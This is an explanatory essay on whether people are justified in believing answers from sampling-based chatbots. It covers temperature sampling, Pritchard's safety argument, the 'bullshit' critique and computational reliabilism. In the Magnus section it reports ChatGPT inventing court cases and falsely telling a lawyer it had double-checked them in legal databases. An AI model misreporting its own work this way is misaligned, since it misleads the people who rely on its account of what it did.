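# When Deference to a Probabilistic AI System Is Epistemically Warranted

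## Deferring to a system that samples its answers

In epistemology, deference means believing a claim, or adopting a probability, because a source gave it. People defer to doctors, encyclopaedias and thermometers, and now to chatbots, which answer questions using a large language model (a neural network that predicts text). Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, and some philosophers and critics conclude that nobody should believe a claim merely because a chatbot produced it. Others, including Lange (2025) in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, think some AI systems have proved reliable enough to warrant deference, within limits.

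Suppose a woman sorting old family letters asks a chatbot what year a small railway station near her grandparents' village closed, and it answers "1964". The date would establish when one of the letters was written, but she has no local history to consult and nobody to ask. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) asks more generally whether to believe what appears in the chat window without confirmation from another source. He compares chatbots with an online shop's website. When the site lists an item as out of stock, he believes it, acts on it and would repeat it to anyone who asked, though he knows the site is sometimes wrong. He asks whether a chatbot could deserve even that much belief.

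The situation is common. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, describe language models as rivals to search engines for questions that call for synthesis, and ask when and on what basis people should trust what the models provide. A survey of how many people believe what chatbots tell them would not answer that question. The woman can ask what she is justified in believing about the station without first settling whether the chatbot has a mind.

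### Warrant, reliability and reliance

Epistemic warrant is what justifies holding a belief or relying on a claim. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, take two features of it from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga: warrant comes in degrees, and it is distinct from truth. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, gives the example of someone who believes, for no good reason, that the number of stars in the universe is even. That person may be right but has no justification. Conversely, if the woman took her date from a careful printed history of the railway whose one misprint was that date, she would be justified in believing it, but wrong. So learning next year whether the station closed in 1964 or 1965 will not by itself show whether she was sensible to believe the chatbot.

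A process's reliability is the proportion of its outputs that are true over a stated class of cases. Reliabilism, the theory Beddor surveys, makes justification largely a matter of how reliably a person formed the belief. Alvin Goldman, who developed the theory in most detail, named no exact threshold because he held that "justified" is vague, like "tall". Most reliabilists set the bar somewhere below 100 percent, so a reliably formed belief can be false. If the chatbot gives the right year for 95 of every 100 closed stations, someone who asked about all 100 and believed every answer would hold five false beliefs. On the simplest version of the theory, those five beliefs would be as justified as the other 95.

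The definition needs the words "over a stated class of cases" because the same chatbot may do well on city terminals and badly on village halts. Magnus doubts that a single percentage for chatbots means much, since error rates differ between products, change when developers alter a model, and vary with the topic and the wording of the question.

A track record is a source's checked past successes and failures on a stated class of questions. It is evidence of the source's reliability but may not match it. For example, a chatbot that gets 80 percent of station dates right, with independent errors, will get a perfect score on about one in nine ten-question checks.

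Relying on something is weaker than believing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* reports Richard Holton's account, on which a person relies on an event by planning as if it will happen, even while doubting that it will. The woman could pencil "1964?" on the folder and arrange the other letters around that date without quite believing it. Most philosophers think trust is reliance plus something further. Annette Baier distinguished the two by what happens when they fail. A broken alarm clock disappoints its owner, while a friend who breaks a promise betrays the person who trusted them. Whether people could ever appropriately trust a chatbot in the way they trust each other is a separate dispute. Neither Magnus's shop website nor the date of a station closure requires that kind of trust.

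Two people can defer to the same answer with very different warrant. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) distinguishes uninformed deference, where the user accepts an output because that is easiest, from informed deference, where reliable signals support accepting it, and misinformed deference, where misleading signals make acceptance look well supported. The woman's deference would be uninformed if she believed "1964" because she was tired, informed if she believed it because she had checked the chatbot on twenty other stations, and misinformed if she believed it because the answer came with a precise reference to a railway gazette that does not exist. Her belief would be the same in each case, and possibly true. The paper treats misinformed deference as especially damaging because a careful user goes wrong by relying on the wrong signals.

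### How a language model draws a word

A language model takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. A program then chooses one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the model is given "So long and thanks for" and assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Once the program has picked "all", the model computes new probabilities and assigns "the" 0.77. Answering a question works the same way. After "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?", one would expect "Charles" to be very probable, and "Darwin" after it.

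The probabilities start out as raw scores, called logits, one for each word in the vocabulary. As the University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series* explains, a function called softmax converts them. It raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of them all, so that every value lies between 0 and 1 and the values add up to 1. Before this step the program divides each score by a setting called the temperature, T. In symbols, a word with score s has probability

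exp(s / T) ÷ (the sum of exp(s′ / T) over the scores s′ of all the words).

Suppose the model has only three candidates for the year, "1964", "1965" and "1962", with scores of 3, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials of these scores are 20.09, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 23.80, gives probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. At temperature 0.5, the scores double to 6, 2 and 0, the exponentials become 403.4, 7.39 and 1, and the probability of "1964" rises to about 0.98. Raising the temperature to 2 makes the probabilities more even.

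| Temperature | "1964" (score 3) | "1965" (score 1) | "1962" (score 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.002 |

The program then generates a random number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, a number below 0.84 yields "1964", one between 0.84 and about 0.96 yields "1965", and anything higher yields "1962". Producing an output by random draws from a learned probability distribution is called stochastic generation. If a hundred people asked about the station, about 84 would get 1964, eleven would get 1965 and four would get 1962 (the figures are rounded). The drawn year becomes part of the text that the model continues, so someone who got "1965" and then asked why the station closed would probably get an explanation that fits 1965.

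As the temperature falls towards zero, the program gets closer to always picking the highest-scoring word, which is called greedy decoding. Temperature never changes the ranking of the candidates, so if the station closed in 1965, a lower-ranked answer, cutting the temperature from 1 to 0.5 lowers the chance of a correct answer from 0.11 to 0.02.

Users cannot always adjust the temperature. On Amazon's cloud service, customers using Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, must leave the temperature at 1.0 or unset, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page. The same page lists the model's "thinking" as always on. The model generates working before its answer, and the program draws the words of that working too. The chance that such a system ends on "1964" therefore depends on all the lines of working it might have drawn, so the three-candidate example is a simplification.

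### Three meanings of "probabilistic"

People call these systems probabilistic, and they can mean any of three things by it.

People who call a system probabilistic may mean that it draws its output at random. A lottery machine does this, though it has learned nothing from data and outputs no probabilities.

Or they may mean that the system learned from statistics, so its behaviour reflects frequencies and correlations in its training examples. A spam filter can be probabilistic in this sense alone. It learned from millions of emails, yet it always gives the same message the same verdict, either "spam" or "not spam", with no probability attached.

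Or they may mean that the answer itself is a probability, such as a 70 percent chance of rain or a diagnostic score of 0.2 for a tumour. Weather services and hospitals mostly get such numbers from data, but people can also work out probabilities by counting combinations, as they did for printed cards that list the odds of each poker hand. Such a card involves no chance and no training.

A chatbot normally combines random sampling with statistical learning, and some of its answers also state a probability. Suppose the woman asks how certain the date is and gets "90%". She could now confuse three numbers. The first is the probability of 0.84 that the model gave to the word "1964". The second is the share of repeated answers that would name 1964, which matches the 0.84 in the toy example but can differ from it when the system writes out its working first or words its answers in different ways.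 The third is the "90%", which is itself sampled text. None of them is automatically the probability that the station closed in 1964. Vardi and Sedoc distinguish the same three in their review of ways to assess a model's output, and they point out that a model may express high confidence in a recommendation and still reverse it when asked again.

Writers on the subject do not always keep the meanings apart. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, hold that generation remains stochastic even under greedy decoding, because training begins from random weights and ends in a model that encodes frequencies and correlations. That is true of how the model came about, but once training is over, a system that always takes the top-scoring word will give the woman and everyone else the same year, apart from some technical complications about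 reproducibility. Floridi and colleagues also conclude that people must examine the outputs critically, because these models capture how words follow one another in text and cannot discern truth. That reason, whatever its merits, would apply equally to a model with the randomness switched off.

### The disputed inference

Variation between sampled answers did matter in *In re Weber* (October 2024), a case in a New York court that deals with estates and trusts. An expert witness had used Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot, to cross-check his calculation of damages, but could not recall what he had typed into it or explain how it worked. The court entered the same question on three of its computers, asking what $250,000 invested in a particular index fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth at the end of January 2021. The results were $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000.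 The spread is about 0.3 percent, and the judge accepted that it was not large, but held that "the fact there are variations at all" put Copilot's reliability and accuracy in question.

The court had better grounds than this. Nobody had offered any evidence of Copilot's reliability, and the ruling required lawyers to disclose AI-generated evidence and said that it should go through a hearing before admission. It is also unclear that sampling caused the variation, since Copilot may have looked up different data on each machine. Still, the remark moves from the mere existence of variation to doubt about the source, and it does so without comparing any of the three figures with a correct one. Set out in full, and aimed at sampling, the reasoning goes:

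1. The system draws its output at random.
2. So the same question, put in the same way, could have produced a different output.
3. If a system could have produced a different output, nobody should believe a claim merely because that system produced it.
4. So nobody should believe a claim merely because this system produced it.

For the station, step 2 is plainly true at temperature 1, where about sixteen people in a hundred would read some other year. Step 3 connects a fact about the program to a rule about belief, and it is easy to leave unstated, as the judge did.

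On related views, the mere possibility of a different output is not enough to rule out deference. Vardi and Sedoc's own test runs the same question repeatedly and assigns a recommendation no warrant if the model's preference actually changes between runs; stable recommendations go on to further tests. Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, grants that such systems are generally reliable but objects that their answers could too easily have been false.

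People who think the woman could be justified in believing a sampled answer point to three possible sources of warrant. The first is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that nine in ten of the dates the chatbot marks as 90 percent certain are right. (Magnus uses "calibration" to mean testing a source on matters one already knows, which is a way of compiling a track record.) The second is a track record, such as the twenty stations she checked earlier. The third is an understanding of the mechanism, such as knowing whether the system found the year in a railway archive or only generated a plausible one.

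## The case that generative AI cannot be trusted as a source

Pritchard thinks nobody should trust a generative AI system, such as a chatbot, solely because its track record shows that it is usually right. His argument would apply even to a system with a very low error rate.

### Usually right and easily wrong

Pritchard, like Baier, treats trusting a person as different from relying on an object such as an alarm clock. He thinks nobody can properly trust a chatbot in the way they trust a person. An informant who deserves that trust must at least believe what they say, a condition that matters again for testimony, and he holds that a system with no understanding of its own words believes nothing. In that respect he thinks it is closer to a thermometer than to a liar. People might still trust it in the way they trust an object. His argument against doing so runs as follows:

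1. Trusting an object involves relying on it to produce some outcome.
2. Relying on it is appropriate only if that outcome could not easily fail to occur.
3. A source can be right with high probability and still be one that could easily be wrong.
4. Generative AI is indifferent to truth, so it could easily be wrong, even though it is usually right.
5. So it is not appropriate to rely on generative AI as a source of information.
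6. Knowledge also requires that a belief, formed as it was, could not easily have been false.
7. So nobody gains knowledge merely by trusting generative AI.

Step 6 states the condition philosophers call safety. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false when formed in the same way. Pritchard also applies the word to outcomes. A thrill seeker dangling from a penthouse balcony may well survive, but their survival is unsafe because they would die if their grip slipped. The same person watching television in the lounge could not easily fall to their death, so their survival is safe.

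The parachute example supports step 3. Suppose a parachute opens on 99 percent of jumps, but a design flaw brings it close to failing every time. The 99 percent doesn't measure how close each successful jump came to failure. Pritchard thinks the flaw makes the risk intolerable whatever the percentage. As evidence that people think this way, he argues that skydivers carry a reserve chute so that a failure of the main chute could not easily kill them, and would do so even though the main chute rarely fails. A car that barely starts each morning is untrustworthy for the same reason, even if it has never failed to start.

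Pritchard then turns to beliefs. Suppose a man believes that his lottery ticket has lost, purely because the odds of winning are so low, and it has lost. Pritchard denies that the man knows this, because if a few coloured balls had fallen slightly differently, the ticket would have won and his belief would have been false. If the man reads the result in a respected newspaper, he does know, because the newspaper takes great care over lottery results and could not easily have misled him. Pritchard suggests that anyone unconvinced imagine an acquaintance tearing up your ticket after thinking about the odds, without checking the result. You would be appalled, and you would say that the acquaintance did not know the ticket had lost.

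Probability alone cannot explain the difference. Suppose one ticket in fifty million wins, and the newspaper misprints one football score in a hundred thousand. A reader's belief about yesterday's score is then more likely to be false than the man's belief about his ticket. Yet most people would say that the reader knows the score, while according to Pritchard's verdict the man does not know his ticket has lost.

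### Why Pritchard thinks chatbots fail easily

Step 4 extends the argument from parachutes and lotteries to AI, and Pritchard supports it by looking at how chatbots go wrong. They sometimes invent facts, and sometimes invent sources to back them up, errors usually called hallucinations. A railway historian who gives the wrong year for a station closure has either misremembered it while trying to get it right or said something they believe to be false. Pritchard finds neither pattern in a hallucinating chatbot. When a user points out the error, the chatbot usually concedes it at once. He takes this as a sign that it was not confused, and a deceiver would have had reason to stand by the story. He concludes that the system works with a defective standard for a good answer, one on which accuracy is optional. He calls this "epistemic indifference", a term he borrows from Johan Fredrikzon.

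Pritchard's other evidence is that a system may describe one image correctly and get another completely wrong, even though the two differ only slightly in their pixels and look identical to a person. He infers that the system never saw what was in either picture and was only imitating the descriptions that people give. The study he cites is from 2019 and showed this effect in image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories, so it is weaker evidence about the systems that now write descriptions.

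Pritchard explains why chatbots are usually right despite their indifference to truth. Developers train them on huge quantities of human writing, and a system that imitates what a knowledgeable person would say will usually say something true. But on his account, nothing in that process stops it from producing a falsehood that looks equally suitable. So a chatbot can be reliable overall even though each of its true answers could easily have been false.

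He grants that chatbots are generally reliable, and he says people can gain knowledge with a chatbot's help if they check what it produces. If the woman with the letters took "1964" to a newspaper archive and found a report of the last train, she would know the date, and the chatbot would have helped by narrowing her search to that year's papers. He allows that developers might make later AI trustworthy by removing whatever makes the present kind unsafe. He is less hopeful about agentic AI, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, because developers usually build it on generative AI.

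Someone could agree with him that the woman does not know the date and still think she is justified in believing "1964", since justified beliefs can fall short of knowledge. But he also concludes that she should not rely on the chatbot's word alone. Pencilling "1964?" on the folder and arranging the other letters around that year already counts as relying on it.

### Five ways of judging a source

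Even if Pritchard is wrong about reliance, and a source deserves belief if it is right often enough, the woman would still need some way to tell whether her chatbot is right that often. Magnus describes five methods people use to assess claims from unfamiliar sources, and argues that chatbots undermine all of them.

One way to judge a claim is by authority, believing it because an established source made it. Magnus thinks a chatbot cannot have authority because it models only how people talk and has no independent connection to what they are talking about. He imagines training a language model on chess game records, commentary and fan chatter, then asking it to play. It might play decently, but it would sometimes attempt an illegal move or reply with an anecdote about Bobby Fischer.

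Magnus considers the counterexample of a language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained only on records of the board game Othello. They found strong evidence that the model had developed an internal representation of the board. Magnus answers that a chatbot's training text includes far more than game records. Any model of the board it acquired would be part of its model of discourse as a whole, where essays on Shakespeare's *Othello* could also influence its next move.

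Magnus thinks quotations have the same weakness. In 2023 a judge fined two lawyers for citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When one of them asked whether the cases were real, ChatGPT replied that it had double-checked them in legal databases, which it could not access. Some chatbots can now search databases, so the case partly reflects the limits of an early product. But Magnus worries more generally that only numerical weights inside the model distinguish the passage it is quoting from all other text, and that something else in the conversation can outweigh them.

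Style is another common guide to expertise. It works fairly well among people, since someone who writes like a physicist has usually learned some physics. A language model can acquire the style without the physics, so its paragraphs can look equally expert whether or not they are true, and only an expert may notice the mistakes.

Magnus thinks that judging a chatbot's claim by its plausibility can help a reader reject it but gives little reason to believe it. The woman could reject "1764" without any research, since nobody was running passenger trains then. Magnus did something similar when he asked ChatGPT about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, an idea from the philosophy of science, and it told him that the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Popper and Lewis are obviously wrong, since neither name appears in the name of the thesis. But "1964" sounding right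 is a poor reason to believe it. When a person sincerely asserts something plausible, that may be reason enough to believe them, at least when little is at stake, because people usually signal when they are guessing. Magnus holds that a chatbot does not distinguish guesses from assertions, so its confident or hesitant phrasing does not show whether it is guessing.

Readers can test an ordinary source on topics they know, because it would be a coincidence if the source became unreliable exactly where their own knowledge ends. Magnus found a case in which this kind of test led ChatGPT to give a worse answer. When he asked about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis without asking anything else first, ChatGPT replied that it had no information, which was reasonable because only a handful of papers use the name. When he first asked about inductive risk, a well-known related topic, ChatGPT answered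 well, but then wrote several paragraphs about the thesis that were often terrible. A user who knew about inductive risk would have been reassured by the first answer just before getting the bad one. Magnus got these results with ChatGPT 3.5 in 2023, and newer systems may not repeat them, but a chatbot's answer still depends on the whole conversation, including the questions a careful user asks to test it.

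The remaining method is to consult several sources and believe only what more than one of them supports. Magnus thinks that asking several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, is little better than asking once. Even if the three computers in *In re Weber* had produced identical figures, that would not have satisfied him. Consulting a chatbot alongside traditional sources is sounder, but he sees little reason to include the chatbot in that case.

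Magnus does not claim to have proved that nobody can trust a chatbot, since there may be other methods, and people can combine these five. He ends with advice adapted from the sociologist Harry Collins that people should not trust a chatbot unless they can clearly explain their reason. If somebody tested the woman's chatbot on ten thousand station closures and published the results, she would have such a reason, at least until the developer changed the model. Those results could persuade Magnus, but Pritchard could accept them and still object.

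### The charge of bullshit

Both philosophers connect chatbots with bullshit, a word Harry Frankfurt turned into a technical term. Unlike a liar, who has to pay attention to the truth in order to hide it, a bullshitter does not care what the truth is and talks to impress or persuade, so what he says may well be true. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* reproduces a passage in which Frankfurt says that the bullshitter deceives people about "his enterprise" by letting them think he is trying to tell them how things are.

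Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, applied the term "bullshit" to chatbots in a 2024 paper also titled "ChatGPT is bullshit". It was read more than 400,000 times within weeks, according to Times Higher Education. The philosophers object to the word "hallucination" because it suggests that a chatbot normally perceives the world and has briefly misperceived it. They think a chatbot does the same thing whether it is right or wrong.

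"ChatGPT is bullshit" (Hicks, Humphries and Slater, 2024) distinguishes two grades of bullshit. Soft bullshit is speech or text produced without concern for its truth. Hard bullshit also involves an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda. The paper argues that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, whether or not it has a mind. If it has no intentions, then it does not intend to convey truths. If it does have intentions, they come from its design, and its designers built it to produce text that resembles human writing. Either way, it has no concern for truth. The paper accepts that rocks, which also have no concern for truth, are not bullshitters, because they do not produce sentences that look like attempts to state facts, as ChatGPT does. It is more tentative about hard bullshit, since that requires crediting ChatGPT with something like a goal of passing for an ordinary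 speaker.

Landes (2025), in *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, considers what it would mean for someone trying to learn from a chatbot if its output were bullshit. We can learn from a known liar. If a friend wants people to think he is an insomniac and always understates his sleep, then his claim to have slept three hours shows that he slept longer. If he is bullshitting and has no idea how long he slept, we learn nothing about his sleep from his claim.

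Landes thinks people can still learn from bullshit when they are able to check it. He imagines a bored gallery visitor who remarks, to sound clever, that the village behind Monet's haystacks depicts both stasis and change. A companion looks again and sees that this is so. When the visitor admits to bullshitting, the companion still has reason to believe the remark, because the painting supports it. Landes therefore recommends that people use chatbots for things within their "epistemic reach", such as code they can run or a moral argument they can think through. The station date is more like the friend's night's sleep than the painting, because the woman has no local history to consult. On Landes's advice, she should not take the chatbot's word for it.

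Pritchard (2026), in *AI and Bullshit*, thinks the charge that AI bullshits is strictly false. Bullshitters care more about other things than about truth, whereas AI, in his view, has no motives. He therefore has reservations even about calling it indifferent, the word his other paper relies on. The indifference in step 4 is best read as a fact about how the system produces its answers, not as an attitude.

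Pritchard thinks that AI and bullshitters are untrustworthy for similar reasons. Suppose an honest person and a bullshitter both say mostly true things. The honest person's statements depend on what is true, so they could not easily have been false, whereas the bullshitter would have said something false if it had served him better. Pritchard argues that people form their beliefs in response to a physical and social world, while AI learns only from the record of people's responses, so nothing ties its output to how things are.

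*The Polite Liar* (2025) puts the fault in the incentives that developers create in training, again without appealing to motives. On its account, one can judge a system's outputs as claims to knowledge without deciding whether the system knows anything. A chatbot that answers "Your package arrives Tuesday" with no access to tracking data has made an unjustified assertion, whatever happens inside it. This complaint is easier to test than the others because an investigator can find out whether the chatbot had the tracking data. Developers can also respond to it by changing what they reward.

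### Plausibility in place of evaluation

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) raise an objection in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that would apply even if chatbots were never wrong. They divide human judgement into seven stages, from taking in the surroundings to weighing values, and argue that a language model does something different at each. For example, people begin with perception and a social setting, while the model begins with text. People can notice that they are unsure and hold back, but according to the paper, the model has to produce an answer, and when it writes "I'm not sure" it is only producing more text. Researchers can partly test that last claim by comparing the confidence a system states with how often it is right.

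They call the resulting condition "epistemia", in which plausible language replaces evaluation and users feel that they know something without having judged it. A search engine returns documents for the user to compare, while a chatbot returns a single answer that leaves out the disagreements between sources. They distinguish epistemia from automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much, because that term implies a machine that could in principle deserve the trust. They also state that epistemia does not depend on error rates and persists when a system's answers are accurate.

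This makes epistemia an odd reason to doubt a particular answer. If it is compatible with perfect accuracy, its presence does not make "1964" any less likely to be right. The complaint cannot simply be that the woman has not weighed the evidence herself, because she would not do so if she looked the year up in a printed railway history either. The difference must be that the historian weighed some of the evidence for her. Quattrociocchi and colleagues hold that nothing inside a language model tests claims, so when she accepts its answer, neither she nor the system has evaluated it.

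### What the objections blame

If the developers switched off the random sampling, they would answer the complaint that the program might have given a different year, but almost all of the sceptical case would remain.

These arguments do not depend on random sampling, although sceptics often use the language of chance. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe a chatbot's answer as a random walk from word to word, but they say that greedy decoding only changes how the system moves through those probabilities and adds no constraint connected with truth. Hicks, Humphries and Slater mention that a higher temperature makes falsehoods more likely, yet their argument about intentions would hold at any temperature.

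Pritchard's argument does not rest on a system's random drawing either, and he never mentions it. In his example of the two pictures, what changes is the picture, and a system with no randomness could fail in the same way. The parachute nearly fails because of how someone built it. Only the lottery involves a random draw, and he uses it to show how close a false belief can be to a true one. A chatbot that told everyone "1964" could still be unsafe on his account if, say, a trivial rewording of the question would have produced "1958". So neither switching off the randomness nor proving it harmless would answer his argument.

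He mainly blames indifference to truth, as do Landes and the three Glasgow philosophers. Magnus blames both indifference and a lack of contact with the world, while Quattrociocchi and colleagues mainly blame a lack of contact and a lack of evaluation. The remedy depends on the diagnosis. If the problem is a lack of contact, connecting the chatbot to a railway archive might help, though Quattrociocchi and colleagues expect such additions to make a system more convincing without making it more knowledgeable.

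Pritchard's argument against trusting the chatbot depends largely on a claim in his paper on bullshit, that nothing connects its answers to the facts in the way that air temperature affects a thermometer's reading. He needs this claim because a lack of concern for truth isn't enough to disqualify a source. A thermometer has no concern for truth either, and people still learn the temperature from it.

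## The case for treating AI as a reliable instrument

*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) uses a thermometer to explain the distinction between informants and mere sources of information, which the philosopher Miranda Fricker developed from the work of Edward Craig. People can question an informant's honesty, accept a retraction or complain about an evasive reply, but with a thermometer they check only whether its readings are right. Some philosophers think people should judge AI output in the same way. On this view, if the process behind an output is reliable, a person is justified in believing it, even if they cannot explain why the system is usually right.

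### Good and bad ways of forming beliefs

The idea comes from reliabilism. Goldman (1979) arrived at the theory in *What Is Justified Belief?* by noticing that the ways of forming beliefs everyone distrusts, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation, usually lead to error, while perception, memory and good reasoning usually lead to truth. Reliability also explains why some beliefs are more justified than others. Someone who had a good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards is more justified in believing they saw one than someone who caught a distant glimpse, because distant glimpses mislead people more often.

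Goldman denied that people must be able to defend a belief for it to be justified. Someone may learn a fact from excellent evidence, forget the evidence and keep the belief. They could no longer defend it, but Goldman held that it was still justified. Chatbot users often can't defend the beliefs they get from a chatbot because they never had the evidence.

In 2006, the epistemologist Ernest Sosa held that knowledge gained from an instrument and knowledge gained from what other people say both rest on the reliability of the source. Eamon Duede argues that AI systems are not instruments, because scientists can understand how an ordinary instrument works but not how an AI system does.

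Goldman's original theory has to change to cover instruments. He counted only events inside the believer's nervous system as part of the belief-forming process, though "with some hesitation". Suppose two people read identical-looking thermometers, one accurate and one faulty. The same things happen in both their heads, so their beliefs are equally justified under the theory. For the thermometer's accuracy to matter, the thermometer has to count as part of the process.

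*The Adequacy of Alvin Goldman's Reliabilist Theory of Justified Belief* (Rabinowitz, 2006) describes an old objection to the idea that reliability is enough, known as the clairvoyance problem. If someone had a dependable power of clairvoyance, many philosophers would say that the beliefs it gave them were unjustified, even though the process was reliable. The woman with the letters could be in a similar position. Perhaps her chatbot is right about 99 percent of station closures, but nobody has ever checked, and she believes "1964" without any reason to think the chatbot is good at dates. Goldman's theory counts her belief as justified, but the clairvoyance problem suggests that something is missing.

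### A noisy scale and a false sentence

An instrument can give good grounds for belief even if its readings are partly random. Suppose electrical noise in a kitchen scale's sensor makes the same bag of flour read 498, 503 and then 501 grams. If the readings follow a bell curve centred on the true weight, with a standard deviation of 2 grams, about 95 percent of them will fall within 4 grams of it. A cook who assumes the true weight is within 4 grams of the reading, so between 496 and 504 grams when the scale shows 500, will therefore be right about 95 times in 100.

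The cook would do much worse by believing that the flour weighs 500 grams to the nearest gram, which would be true only about one time in five. The scale's reliability therefore depends on what the cook concludes from the reading, and a cook who knows roughly how far the readings scatter can choose a conclusion that is nearly always true. A rule against believing any source that could have given a different output seems too strict, because it would rule out believing this scale.

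Averaging several weighings reduces the scatter but does not help if the scale always reads 10 grams too high. Reynolds (2026) points out in *Grounding Without Corrective Control* that people can find that kind of fault by using standard weights or by noticing repeated problems in later steps that rely on the readings.

Much of this applies to a chatbot. Its output can vary from one response to the next and still be right in a high proportion of cases, and its users don't need to understand neural networks, just as the cook doesn't need to understand the sensor. It is harder to apply a margin of error to a chatbot's claims. The cook's reading of 500 grams can be off by 3 grams and still support a true belief, but "the station closed in 1964" is false if the station closed in 1965.

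The woman could settle for a vaguer claim, such as "the station closed in the 1960s". But to know how vague to be, she would have to know how the chatbot's wrong answers are spread, and they may not cluster around the right one as the scale's readings do. Some claims also have no obvious vaguer version. If the chatbot gives the wrong name for the last stationmaster, the right name may not resemble it.

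Rathkopf (2025), in *From Hallucination to Reliability*, traces this difference to the complexity of generative AI's outputs. A scale yields one number, while a generative model yields something with many parts, such as an essay, an image or the structure of a protein. There are about 10^130 possible protein sequences 100 units long, and no set of training examples could settle which outputs in a space that large are realistic. A model that goes beyond its examples will therefore sometimes be wrong, and the errors can be large. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of molecules, has produced detailed structures where none exist. Image generators used in medicine have added a fracture-like line to an image of an unbroken bone.

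Errors also accumulate in long answers. If a chatbot's reply contains ten statements, each with a 95 percent chance of being true, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are true is about 60 percent (0.95^10). Someone who believes the whole reply is using a much less reliable process than someone who takes one date from it.

Rathkopf thinks such systems can still give scientists knowledge, but he assesses the reliability of the whole workflow, not just the model. Researchers use what they know about proteins or the weather to reject bad outputs, or to limit what they conclude from them. He compares this with looking at a mix of cat photographs and computer-generated cat pictures. The generated ones mislead a person who takes them all for photographs, but not a person who can tell which are which and draws only the conclusions each picture supports. Rathkopf thinks this works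 only in fields with enough mature knowledge to build such checks. A railway historian could check "1964" against much else that she knows, but the woman with the letters cannot.

### Signs that an algorithm is reliable

In 2018 Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed computational reliabilism, a version of Goldman's theory for epistemically opaque computer systems, whose users do not know all the steps that matter to the result. They wrote about computer simulations, and Durán later extended the theory to machine learning. According to Schmidt and Blatt's *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (2026), its core claim is that a person's belief about a result is justified if it comes from a reliable computational process. They stress that the theory also requires people to give reasons for thinking that the process is reliable. This requirement makes it more demanding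 than Goldman's theory and offers an answer to the clairvoyance problem, since the woman who has no reason to trust her chatbot would not meet it.

The reasons come from what Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, calls reliability indicators. He sorts them into three types:

- Technical performance covers accuracy, error rates, checks that the program does what its designers intended, and robustness analysis, which tests whether the results hold up when conditions change.
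- Computer-based scientific practice covers the concepts, models and theories that the developers built into the algorithm, and how well they did so.
- The social construction of reliability covers the process by which scientists and other communities accept or reject an algorithm, through debate, replication and clinical trials, for example.

A face-recognition program might score well on all of them. Its developers might have tested it on a well-kept database of passport photographs, used industry standards for measuring faces and published their results for other specialists to challenge.

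An indicator of reliability, such as a clinical trial, is evidence that justifies people in thinking an algorithm's outputs are mostly true. Durán writes that indicators "confer" reliability, which can mislead. A trial does not make more of the outputs true unless it leads developers to fix a fault, just as weighing a known kilogram does not make a scale more accurate unless someone then adjusts the scale.

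A chatbot fits the scheme unevenly. Developers can offer plenty of technical test results, but it is hard to name the theory of railway history that a chatbot applies when it dates a station closure. Use by millions of people is also not the same as specialists accepting its answers after examining them. *AI as an Epistemic Technology* notes that good reasons to trust a method do not automatically become reasons to trust a new technology derived from it. Even if a language model has excellent test results, a tax-advice tool built on it would still need its own.

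### Rare but serious errors

Paul Humphreys, the philosopher whose definition of epistemic opacity Durán uses, argued in a recorded 2020 talk that reliabilism is the wrong theory for neural networks because it counts errors but ignores how serious they are. Durán illustrates this with a face-recognition program that police use to identify suspects. The program has an excellent record, but then it identifies an innocent person as the culprit. One mistake among many thousands of correct identifications barely changes the proportion of true outputs, so a reliabilist should still consider the program reliable. Humphreys thinks an error this serious can be enough reason to stop judging it reliable. Durán calls such cases statistically insignificant but serious errors, or SIS-Errors.

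In 1996, an Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance software had tried to store a number for the rocket's horizontal velocity in a space too small to hold it. Engineers had reused the software from the Ariane 4, where it had always worked. Judged only by its count of successes, the software was still highly reliable after the explosion, but hardly anyone would have called it that.

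Durán agrees that the problem is real. He answers that serious errors show something was wrong with the indicators, and he distinguishes three faults.

An indicator may be inadequate, meaning that it supports the algorithm only in certain conditions. A program tested on uncovered faces may misidentify people once they start wearing surgical masks. Durán thinks people should then suspend their confidence in the program until the original conditions return or the developers adapt it. They need not lose confidence permanently, just as someone with good eyesight does not stop trusting their eyes after one foggy day.

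An indicator may be incorrect. Durán's example is a neural network whose developers claimed it could tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces, with about 95 percent accuracy. The accuracy came almost entirely from matching facial traits between training and testing databases, and the developers had no theory of what leads people to commit crimes. Durán argues that once a better indicator becomes available, people who relied on the old one have to give it up, even if that means no longer believing the outputs.

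An indicator may also be missing. NarxCare, a program that assesses patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs, wrongly flagged a patient, Kathryn, because the records listed her pets' prescriptions under her name. Nobody assessing the program had considered pets. For cases like this, Durán relies on the social indicators, under which doctors and researchers should debate the program's merits and check its most consequential outputs, such as a flag on a particular patient.

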